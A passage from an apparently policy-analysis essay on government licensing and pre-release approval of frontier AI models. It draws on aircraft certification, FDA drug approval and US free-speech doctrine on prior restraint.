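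The main danger of a power to block models is that an administration could use it for political ends. The administration that imposed controls on Anthropic is also fighting it in court, and such a power would give it leverage in that dispute. A statute could limit this abuse by requiring published criteria, written reasons and quick appeals. Anthropic might be safer under a formal veto with those limits than it was under a system that officially had no veto. Stout's worry about large companies also applies, because Anthropic can afford a long review and a startup might not survive one. Restricting the rule to the most capable models would mostly solve that problem.

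Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a scheme in more detail. A developer would need a regulator's approval before a very large training run and again before deployment, and could not proceed if the regulator didn't respond. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after deployment. Salvador lists several difficulties: developers might deploy without permission, there is no agreement on how to establish that a model is ready, experiments on models are unreliable, and the regulator has to avoid wasting time on models that are obviously safe.

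Aircraft certification also shows how a veto can become a formality. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved, partly because Boeing had not told it enough. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

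Drug approval is the other common template. Carpenter and Ezell point out that, besides the uncertainty about harms, it is hard to define the regulated product, since an AI model, unlike a pill, keeps changing. Several companies may also share responsibility for the result, such as one that trains the model and another that builds a medical service on it. Still, Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests and experience with lighter forms of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

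Drug regulation offers a useful compromise on deadlines, because the FDA has target dates for its decisions but a missed date does not count as approval. But in 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under time pressure may approve too easily even when missing the deadline would not mean automatic approval.

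### Free speech and the power to license

Any American licensing scheme would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts presume that a rule requiring official permission before publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed this would endanger national security.

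Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled against the government's export licensing rules for encryption source code because programmers use code to express ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

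The argument for protection is probably strongest for open weights, because putting a file online for anyone to read resembles publishing. Running a paid service on a company's own servers looks more like ordinary business, which governments routinely regulate. This is unfortunate for safety policy, because approval before release matters most for open weights.

If courts did treat a release as speech, a licensing law would need strong safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. These requirements fit poorly with a rule that lets the regulator delay a model for as long as it needs, and better with a fixed deadline and one short extension. OpenAI's proposal largely avoids the problem because CAISI could not block a release.

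Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly. The Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 judges stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A president would therefore find it hard to build a durable licensing system out of old statutes.

Courts can strike down a government demand even when it is presented as advice. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young readers. The commission could not ban books, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this was censorship in practice. A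 developer could make the same argument against an informal request to hold back a model, but it would first have to persuade a court that releasing the model was speech, and be willing to sue the government that was testing its product.
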